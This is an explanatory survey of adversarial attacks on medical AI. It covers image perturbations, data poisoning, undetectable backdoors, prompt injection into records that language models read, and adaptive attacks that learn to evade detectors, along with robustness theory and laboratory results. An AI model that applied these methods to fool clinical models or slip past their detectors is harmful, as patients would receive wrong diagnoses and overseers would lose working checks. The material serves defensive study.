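# Adversarial machine learning against medical AI, and attacks that learn to defeat learned defences

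## Medical AI systems and the ways they can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. In medicine, these systems include programs that look for disease in scans, programs that estimate a patient's risk of dying or deteriorating, and language models that summarise records or answer patients' questions. Many of them serve as clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians on diagnosis, risk, treatment or prescribing. All of them make mistakes even when no one is attacking them, but in an attack someone alters an image, a record, a document or a set of training examples so that the software gives the output they want.

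Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built image classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, and made all three fail by changing the images in ways too faint for a person to see. They stressed that such an attacker only has to submit an image, without touching the model or the computers that host it. The security of a medical AI system therefore depends heavily on where its inputs come from and who handles them on the way.

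### From patient to decision

A hospital scan passes through several systems before and after a model processes it. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes an arrangement in which CT scanners send each study to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the hospital's image archive. Once the technologist completes the study, the archive forwards it to an AI server in the cloud, which selects the algorithms to run on each series of images. The algorithms produce image overlays, which go back to the archive for the radiologist to check. They also produce summary results, which go through a message router to the reporting software, where a dictation macro inserts them into the radiologist's report.

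An attacker can interfere at nearly every step, including before the scanner runs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, study models that read microscope images of tissue. They point out that a person in the supply chain could embed a faint pattern in glass slides or cover slips, which the scanner would record along with the tissue. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, an ophthalmologist fixes a patch to the camera lens. After capture, hospital staff and anyone who breaks into the archive can reach the file, and the company that runs the cloud server controls the model itself. As a safeguard, the imaging device could store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each image at capture. Checking the file against its hash later would reveal tampering in the archive, but it would miss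 the patch on the lens.

The route also includes models other than the diagnostic one. File labels are often incomplete or inconsistent, so *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, favours using image-recognition software to identify what a scan shows and send it to the right program. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes other software that helps choose the examination, moves urgent cases up the radiologist's worklist and structures the report. An attacker who altered the worklist model's output could delay a reading without changing any diagnosis.

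A risk score is computed from the electronic health record. Clinicians enter diagnoses and prescriptions, laboratory machines add test results, coders translate the visit into billing codes, and a program converts all of this into a row of numbers. The model uses that row to compute, for example, the probability that the patient will die during the hospital stay. Clinicians and coders can change the numbers without breaking into any system, because they change them with each entry they make. Patients can also change them through the symptoms they describe.

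An attacker cannot change a diagnosis code slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, because the code is either in a patient's record or absent from it. *SurvAttack* (2024), an attack on models that predict the time until an event such as death, changes codes within a patient's history while keeping that history clinically plausible. The attacker only has to submit records and read the predictions. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses the pattern of missing values in a record as a hidden signal to control a model for predicting death.

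Language models take in text from even more authors. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a platform where clinicians type requests and a language model searches and summarises the patient's record. Users asked for an up-to-date problem list, a one-line medical history and help with an uploaded questionnaire. In 8,142 logged events (10.1%), the prompt assigned the model a role, such as a physician preparing the patient for surgery. One user told the model to rely only on notes by physicians or advanced practice providers, but an instruction like this in the prompt does not block access to the other notes.

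The clinician writes only a fraction of what a medical language model receives. The rest may come from colleagues' notes, letters from other hospitals and uploaded forms. Systems with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) add documents that a search program fetches to support the answer. These systems implicitly treat the fetched text as trustworthy, as Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) observe in *MPIB*, a benchmark of attacks on medical language models.

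Other points of entry are hidden from the user. One is the standing prompt that a developer writes when building a medical chatbot on another company's model. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports experiments that used malicious prompts of this kind to try to make models discourage vaccination, push a particular drug and order needless tests. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) considers an intruder who intercepts the user's question and rewrites it before it reaches the model.

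### How models learn, and when each attack acts

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the computer feeds the model an example, compares the output with the correct label and expresses the error as a single number, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. If raising one parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.03, the gradient for that parameter is 3, and the computer lowers the parameter slightly. The computer repeats these steps many times over many examples, until the model has a low loss on the training data.

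An attacker can use the same calculation, but holds the parameters fixed and computes how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then shifts each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of the resulting adversarial example. For a model f and an image x with correct label y, it is an altered image x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y and whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a per-pixel budget of 0.02 lets each pixel change by up to 2% of the full range. Projected gradient descent, a common method, alters the image in many small steps and trims the total change back to the budget after each one. Finlayson and colleagues used 20 steps.

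The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. Wang and colleagues optimised a single faint pattern against one pathology model and cut its accuracy at classifying tissue from about 97% to 12%. Random noise within the same size limit hardly affected accuracy. This is why a model can cope well with grainy scans and worn equipment and still fail under attack.

An attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient directly, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and can either query the model repeatedly or prepare the attack on a surrogate model, which is a copy or imitation of the target. For their black-box tests, Finlayson and colleagues trained a second network of the same design, altered images to attack it, and then used those images against the target.

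The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which manipulate the inputs to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts some of the examples used to train the model, which introduces the fault into its parameters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a poisoner may only have to contribute data once, whereas an attack at run time requires access to the system's inputs.

In a backdoor attack, as Joe and colleagues explain, the attacker first poisons the training data and later places a trigger in an input to make the model give the output the attacker intended. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a hospital that tests it on ordinary patients is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

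Prompt injection, like evasion, happens while the system is in use, but it requires no gradients or corrupted training data. The attacker places text in a language model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction when it should treat it as data. The text can arrive in the user's message (direct injection) or in a document or record that the model reads (indirect injection). *The Model Knows Better* (2026) studies injection into patient records and assumes that the clinician's question is trustworthy but the record is not. Such text is easy to write because the attacker does not need to know anything about the patient's findings.

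### Four questions about an attacker

Whether any of these attacks is realistic depends on who attempts it. A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts attacks along similar lines, and *SoK*, a review of security research on healthcare AI by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), applies the approach to patients, practitioners, software providers, insurers and criminals. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of people who supply training data. Five actors illustrate how much attackers vary in these respects.

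| Actor | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing insider | A diagnosis or score that supports a payment | The model's outputs, not its parameters | Images and codes submitted for their own patients | Many attempts over time, each small enough to survive an audit |
| Outside intruder | Ransom, disruption, stolen records or a changed result | Little at first, more once inside the network | Archives, outdated servers, messages in transit | The cost of a break-in |
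| Data supplier | A hidden fault in the trained model | The general type of model, not its code | The training examples they contribute | A few hundred examples among many thousands |
| Author of web pages | Misleading answers, for instance in favour of a product | Perhaps only that chatbots retrieve web text | Their own pages, but neither the user's question nor the standing prompt | The cost of publishing, with no guarantee of retrieval |
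| Patient | A higher place on a waiting list, or a hidden diagnosis | Usually none | Their own photographs, answers and documents | A few attempts without specialist tools |

Attackers rarely have both access and technical knowledge. The billing insider seeking payment controls the input completely but normally has only black-box access to the model. Patients have no access to the model, but Chang and colleagues note that telemedicine increasingly relies on data that patients provide themselves. The intruder usually starts without control over the training data or the model, but many hospitals still run old operating systems and archive software with known weaknesses. Someone who breaks in through these may be able to poison training data, shut down a diagnostic system or steal records. Attackers can also cooperate, with an insider supplying the images and an engineer supplying the perturbation.

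Training data often comes from people doing ordinary jobs. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, record-keeping personnel, data analysts and research coordinators. They conclude from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a model, whatever the size of the dataset. In a dataset of a million images, 250 examples would make up 0.025%. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory benchmarks, some of which use everyday photographs instead of medical images, so the figures are a poor guide to what a technician could achieve in a working hospital.

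Attacks vary widely in the time and money they need. Wang and colleagues produced their pattern with about 13 minutes of computing and 900 images, although inserting it into a hospital's slides would be a separate problem. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical group that pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, hoping that a model will later learn from the resulting records. They estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000. No such case is on record, and they have low confidence in the scenario.

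### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output they wanted. If someone submits 50 altered scans and gets the desired diagnosis for 40 of them, the rate is 80%. Studies define success differently, and the definition can greatly change the rate. Lee and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-72B, an openly available language model, grade each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4, and counted an attack as successful from grade 2 upwards. In one test, they planted instructions in documents given to the same model, so it graded its own answers. Of these attacks, 53.1% succeeded, but only 7.8% reached grade 3, their threshold for serious harm.

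An adversarial detector is a defence program that tries to tell adversarial examples from ordinary inputs, usually by giving each input a suspicion score. One measure of its performance is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random attacked input above a random clean one. Suppose two attacked images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. There are six ways to pair an attacked image with a clean one, and the attacked image scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

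A hospital has to choose a cut-off score above which the detector raises an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that score above the cut-off, so 180 alarms for 200 attacked images is a rate of 90%. This figure is of little use without the rate of false alarms. Wang and colleagues trained a small detector that caught 99.66% of attacked image patches and passed 98.69% of clean ones. If a laboratory ran it on 100,000 patches, 10 of them attacked, it would probably catch all 10 but would also flag about 1,310 clean patches, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Attacks on hospitals may well be rarer than the 1 in 10,000 assumed here.

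### Why a learned defence is also a target

Measures of this kind also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. In Dong and colleagues' formulation, the developer trains the detector by labelling attacked images 1 and clean images 0, then adjusting its parameters until the classification error is low. The trained detector therefore has a gradient, just as the diagnostic model does. An attacker who can calculate or estimate that gradient can look for a change δ, within the same budget, that both raises the diagnostic model's loss and lowers the detector's suspicion score. An attack designed with the defence in mind is called an adaptive attack.

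Other learned defences have the same problem. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model on them with their correct labels. Dong and colleagues formulate this as a contest between an inner step, which searches for the most damaging change within the budget, and an outer step, which adjusts the model's parameters to withstand it. The model is trained against the attacks that the inner step finds within the developer's chosen budget, so a stronger search, a larger budget or a different kind of change may still defeat it.

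Attacks can also be learned, meaning that they are found through optimisation or training rather than written by hand. A learned attack can take a defence into account as soon as the attacker knows or guesses what that defence is. Wang and colleagues first blurred the images slightly, which removed most of the effect of their pattern. They then included the blurring in the optimisation and obtained a new pattern that lowered the accuracy of all seven models they tested, even with the filter in place. The filter was fixed rather than learned, but the same procedure applies directly to a trained detector. A high detection rate against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who has studied it. It is harder to determine what resources an adaptive attack requires and whether any defence can hold against it.

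### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can prove that an attack must exist, or that a defence must hold, under stated assumptions, but a particular hospital's scanners, staff and software may not satisfy those assumptions. Laboratory experiments show that a particular model fails when an attacker has a particular kind of access, and they usually grant that access from the start. Lee and colleagues, for instance, place the poisoned document in the model's input and measure the effect, without estimating how often such a document would get there. A wrong output also harms nobody until a person or another program acts on it. Some experiments therefore test whether clinicians notice manipulated images or follow bad advice, although participants may be more watchful, or less careful, in a study than on a ward.

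Observing deployed systems comes closest to measuring the risk patients face, but it only captures what somebody notices. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical lung-cancer model that, after poisoning, misses tumours mainly in certain demographic groups. In their scenario, nobody suspects sabotage for years because the errors resemble familiar inequalities in care. A lack of reported attacks could therefore mean either that there were none or that they went undetected. Regulatory documents set out what manufacturers and hospitals must do, but not whether they do it or whether it works.

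The research is also uneven across the three kinds of system. Of the security studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed, 43.8% dealt with evasion by adversarial examples and 41.1% with diagnosis from images, while about 2% dealt with predicting disease risk. Image classifiers may look like the most fragile medical AI partly because researchers have attacked them most often, and the small number of known attacks on risk scores is weak evidence that those scores are safe.

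## What theory says about attacks and defences that learn

Unlike an experiment, a mathematical proof can cover every model that meets its conditions, including risk scores that nobody has tested.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for the change that does the most damage within the perturbation budget. For a model with parameters θ, an image x and its correct label y, the problem is:

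maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes three common measures of size. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it can stay small even when every pixel changes a little. The third measure is the number of altered pixels, or in a patient's record, it would be the number of altered codes.

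Attackers usually can't find the exact best attack on a large neural network, so they follow the gradient to an approximate one. The best attack on a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, can be worked out by hand. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. To raise the score, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. If there are n pixels with an average absolute weight of m, and each changes by ε, the score rises by ε × m × n.

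Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, and the average absolute weight is 0.01. Each pixel moves by one grey level, which is 1/255 of the range from black to white. If every pixel moves in the harmful direction, the score shifts by 1/255 × 0.01 × 50,176, or about 1.97. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the shift has a standard deviation of only about 0.009 (assuming weights of similar size). The harmful shift is 224 times this standard deviation because it grows with the number of pixels, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number.

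A logistic regression model converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A patient with an 80% probability of disease has a score of about 1.39. Lowering the score by 1.97 reduces the probability to 36%, and a change of two grey levels per pixel reduces it to 7%. Random noise of one grey level would typically change the 80% probability by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the full range, though people could still read the digits. Neural networks trained on digits with random noise added still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate on such examples to 17.9%.

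The calculation is exact for logistic regression but only approximate for deep networks. It suggests that risk scores with few inputs are less vulnerable to this kind of attack. With 20 laboratory values, the attacker's advantage over noise is √20, or about 4.5, so the changes have to be larger and a clinician has a better chance of noticing them.

### Defence as a game

Serban and colleagues date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by making deliberate changes to emails. Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which the spammer responds to the filter, so the designer should choose the filter that performs best after that response. Adversarial training has the same structure. Madry and colleagues gave it its usual mathematical form, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, restate as:

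minimise over θ the average, over all training examples (x, y), of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in square brackets is the attacker's problem from above. The developer moves first by fixing θ, and the attacker replies with full knowledge of it. If the developer could solve the attacker's problem exactly, a low final loss would limit the damage from every attack within the budget, at least on the training images. With an approximate solution, a low loss may only mean that the search missed stronger attacks.

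Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven made the gradient useless or misleading, so standard attacks failed even though adversarial examples existed. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues did not have this flaw. It classified 47% of small everyday photographs correctly under attack, compared with 95% for an ordinary network that was not under attack.

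The formula also averages over training images, so the protection may not carry over to new patients. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites a proof that robust training can require far more examples than ordinary training. This is a particular problem in medicine, where expert labels are expensive.

### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

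In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat an image with n pixel values as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Any region that fills at least half of the cube lies close to almost every other point in it. So if a classifier labels less than half of the cube "healthy", nearly all the points with that label are close to a point with a different label.

Their theorem depends on U, the highest density that a class of images reaches anywhere in the cube. U equals 1 if every possible image is equally likely. For a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that an adversarial example exists within Euclidean distance ε is at least:

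1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected the exponent used in this version. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% for any classifier. A distance of 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image changes each pixel by about 1.1 grey levels.

However, images with U = 1 look like television static. Real images fill a tiny part of the cube because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and objects have regular shapes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of that part by fitting a box around each class of images. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, their average estimate implies that U is at least about e^80,000. At that density, the theorem gives no information unless the mean squared change per pixel exceeds about 0.93, on a scale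 where turning a black image completely white is a change of 1. The attacks in the same study needed about 0.0001 or less. The box estimates are rough, since most of the images were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred originals, but the difference between 0.93 and 0.0001 is very large.

Even so, attacks did become easier as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and computer-generated scenes at four resolutions. For one adversarially trained network, the typical change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of seed images fell from about 4.0 grey levels at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.7 at 400 by 400. The theorem cannot explain this, and the researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry, the data or the design of the networks. An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues points to a weakness in training.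 When they enlarged handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block, ordinary classifiers became easier to fool, although the team proved that the best possible classifier would be no easier to fool with the same change per pixel.

None of this work used medical images. Chest X-rays taken in a standard position probably resemble each other even more than photographs of food do, so they are unlikely to meet the theorem's assumption that images are widely spread. The theorem is also uninformative when each pixel can change only slightly. For a maximum change of 0.02 per pixel, the formula gives a negative number even when U = 1.

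Tightly clustered images make a robust classifier possible only if the classes are far enough apart, and in medicine they may not be. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared the "label sharpness" of seven radiology datasets and four sets of everyday images. Label sharpness is high when two very similar images have different labels. It was typically about 2.5 times higher in the radiology sets, where a small tumour can be the only difference between a healthy scan and a diseased one.

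Across the 11 datasets, models trained on sharper labels tended to be more vulnerable to attack, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.77 depending on the network and attack budget. These correlations do not establish a cause, because radiology images differ from everyday ones in many other ways. Konz and Mazurowski also proved that a lower bound on the average distance to an adversarial example shrinks as label sharpness rises, but the true distance could stay well above that bound. Their study still gives the most direct reason to expect medical images to be harder to protect.

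### The price of robustness

Protection against small changes can conflict with accuracy when images with different labels are close together. For example, adding a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that is brighter than its surroundings by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes a healthy image by a Euclidean distance of 2. A classifier cannot keep its answer constant within distance 1 of both images and still tell them apart, because the image halfway between them is at distance 1 from each. Spread over the whole image, a distance of 1 is only 1.1 grey levels per pixel. Under the maximum norm, the classifier could tolerate much larger changes per pixel before this conflict arose, because the lesion changes some pixels by 51 grey levels.

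The conflict can also arise when a model relies on many faint signs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) recounts a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must perform badly under attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that one sturdy sign is right for 90% of patients and an attacker cannot alter it. Each of 10,000 faint signs leans towards the correct diagnosis by 0.04 on average, with random variation of standard deviation 1. Averaging the faint signs reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average is right for more than 99.99% of patients. If an attacker shifts each faint sign by 0.08 towards the wrong diagnosis, the average is wrong for more than 99.99%. A model that uses only the sturdy sign is right for 90% with or without the attack.

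It is unknown whether real scans resemble this example, and the loss of accuracy may be modest when the attack budget ε is small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems where the classifier can take any shape. They compared a robust classifier's boundary between the classes with that of the classifier that makes the fewest possible errors. The distance between the two boundaries is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the minimum-error boundary is smooth enough. Under the √ε limit, cutting the budget to a quarter halves the possible distance. This result describes how the loss shrinks with the budget, but it does not give the number of correct diagnoses a hospital would lose.

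The theory is unsettled even for very simple data. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) lists as an open question whether accuracy and robustness necessarily conflict when the data follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. It also notes that one efficient method for learning robust functions can produce a classifier that is as accurate as the best robust one but is not robust.

### Detecting attacks and resisting them

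A hospital might hope to avoid this problem by detecting altered images and sending them to a person. Tramèr proved that reliable detection is almost as demanding as robust classification. Suppose a model with a detector either labels correctly or rejects every image within distance ε of a clean image, and accepts the clean image itself. Someone could then build a classifier that labels every image within distance ε/2 correctly, without rejecting any:

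1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it raises no alarm, use the model's label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image is within ε/2 of the altered one. Every image in the search is within ε of the clean image, so the model correctly labels any image the detector accepts.

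The proof makes no assumption about the images or the measure of distance, so it holds for scans as well as photographs. Because the search would take far too long in practice, the proof does not rule out good detectors, but it is useful for checking whether a claim about one is plausible. On a standard set of small photographs, a detector that works on 90% of images at a budget of 8/255 implies a classifier that is right on 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Unlimited computing might in principle make such classifiers possible, but he argues that the more likely obstacle is a shortage of data, which the search does not remove.

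The proof concerns detectors that must withstand every change within the budget, so high detection rates against known attacks do not contradict it.

### Certificates from random noise

A developer can sometimes prove that no small change will alter a model's answer for a particular image. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each copy and reports the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) covers the case of Gaussian noise. The answer cannot change for any alteration with a Euclidean norm below the radius R:

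R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is about 0.58. The guarantee works because altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. A shift of 0.29 can reduce the winning answer's share from 99% to no lower than 88%, and reducing it to 50% takes a shift of at least 0.58.

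A distance of 0.58 is about two-thirds of a grey level per pixel if the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, or about 15 grey levels per pixel if it is confined to a 10 by 10 patch. The defender would need noise of about 0.38 to cover a change of one full grey level in every pixel with the same probabilities. That much noise could hide a faint lesion and make the probabilities worse.

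The defender also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If the model gives the same answer on all of 100 noisy copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above about 93%, which certifies a radius of 0.375. With 1,000 copies that all get the same answer, the radius rises to about 0.62, but each scan then takes 1,000 runs of the model. A certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the diagnosis may still be wrong.

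The same arithmetic applies to models without smoothing. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) links a model's error rate on noisy images to the distance between those images and the nearest error. If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.58 of an image that it gets wrong. This holds however real scans are spread through the cube. A hospital could measure the error rate on noisy copies of its own scans, but the distance bound applies to those copies and not to the clean originals.

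Smoothing can also use other kinds of noise and data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the method to data poisoning, with guarantees against an attacker who flips some training labels.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some attackers build the model themselves. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. The company adds a component that changes the output if it finds a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it. A client who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

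This works for any model and any data, as long as the input has room for a signature. A scan has plenty of room, but the handful of inputs to a score may not. A client who can inspect the model's parameters might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore devised another backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the full model and its training data. The company runs the agreed training method honestly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Finding the backdoor would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. However, the proof covers only certain simple models built on random features, so it does not apply directly to the deep networks that read scans.

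The result also limits what testing can prove about robustness. If a training method allows an undetectable backdoor, a client cannot tell a perfectly robust model from one in which every input has an adversarial example. Further training by the client may not help, since the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Smoothing offers some protection, because a client who adds the noise does not have to trust the underlying model. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change to the input.

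A data supplier has much less power than the company that trains the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if training learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. A rule too complex for the defender to learn would also be too complex to plant. In four language models, Kaneko found that the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

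The defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of labelled triggers. A hospital that does not suspect an attack will not have such a set. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key or edit the parameters directly.

### Worst cases and likely attacks

The probabilities in these theorems are shares of images or noisy copies, so the 99.3% in the example above is not the chance that someone will attack a scan. The formulas do not include an attacker's motive, skill or expenses, or the possibility that a radiologist might question the result. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an adversarial example may exist but be too hard to compute.

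Proofs that a model is safe apply to likely attacks more readily than proofs that it is vulnerable. A safety certificate with a radius of 0.58 covers every alteration within that distance, including any that a real attacker would choose. A proof that some harmful alteration exists doesn't show how often anyone will find or use it.

Real attackers may also have no reason to keep their changes small. Serban and colleagues argue that the focus on tiny changes has led to misconceptions about security, because software cannot distinguish a small change from a large one. A change needs to be small only if a person will look at the image. If nobody checks the images, a billing insider could submit another patient's scan, and no perturbation budget or certificate would apply.

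## Laboratory attacks on diagnostic models

Since about 2018, researchers have been attacking medical models in the laboratory, mostly image classifiers. They measure how badly the models fail and how much an attacker has to know to make them fail, which proofs leave open.

### One gradient step, or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, alters an image in a single step:

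x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, with one value for each pixel, and the sign function keeps only whether that value is positive or negative. For example, if three pixels have brightness 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80, and gradients of 3, −0.5 and 0.01, FGSM with a budget of 0.02 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.82. Each pixel moves by the full budget, even the third, which hardly affects the loss.

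FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, but the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of many small steps described earlier, therefore recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_next = clip(x_current + α × sign(∇L))

Here α is the step size, usually smaller than ε, and the clip function keeps the total change within the budget. With steps of 0.01, the first pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.51 and then to 0.52, where it stays as long as its gradient is positive. If the second pixel's gradient turns positive after the first step, PGD brightens that pixel again, whereas FGSM would leave it at 0.28. When the attacker has full access to the model, PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM for the same budget, but it needs one gradient calculation per step.

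### Eye, chest and skin classifiers

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues used PGD to attack the eye, chest and skin classifiers described earlier, which they had modelled on leading systems of the time. They built each classifier by taking ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to recognise everyday photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and training it further on public medical images.

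The researchers also tested adversarial patches. A patch visibly covers part of the image, but the attacker can fill it with any colours. To make one, a program pastes a patch onto a training image at a random position and angle, calculates the gradient for the patch's pixels, and adjusts them to make the desired diagnosis more likely. After many repetitions on different images, the same patch works on new images. An attacker can therefore prepare a patch before the patient arrives, whereas PGD needs the finished image. As a control, the researchers pasted in a real image that the model had classified very confidently as the target diagnosis.

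The table gives the share of test images that each model classified correctly.

| Condition | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

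Accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker pushes both healthy and diseased images towards the wrong answer. Under white-box PGD, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%, so sending uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught the attack. Patches from real images did far less damage than the optimised patches, which suggests that the optimised patches did not work only by covering anatomy or adding signs of disease.

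The black-box results look almost as alarming, but the surrogate was a second network of the same design as the target. An outsider attacking a commercial product would probably know much less about the target.

### What a surrogate has to share with its target

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, pointed out that every earlier black-box study of medical imaging had trained the surrogate and target models on the same data. They studied how well an attack transfers when the two models have less in common. Their attacker could not query the target.

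They trained two network designs, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, on three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease, 14 abnormalities on chest X-rays, and breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in pathology slides. They divided the training images for each task into two halves with no patients in common. Some networks were pretrained, starting with parameters learned on ImageNet, and others started with random parameters.

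The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over both designs. AUC here measures how well the target ranks diseased images above healthy ones. A value below 50% means that the attack has made the target rank healthy images above diseased ones more often than the reverse.

| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained target, no attack** | 94% | 78% | 87% |
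| Both pretrained, same design, same data | 0% | 31% | 61% |
| Both pretrained, different design, same data | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| **Random-start target, no attack** | 86% | 75% | 87% |
| Both random, same design, same data | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Both random, same design, other patients | 56% | 56% | 67% |
| Both random, different design, other patients | 66% | 65% | 74% |
| Both random, different design, half as many other patients' images | 80% | 69% | 71% |

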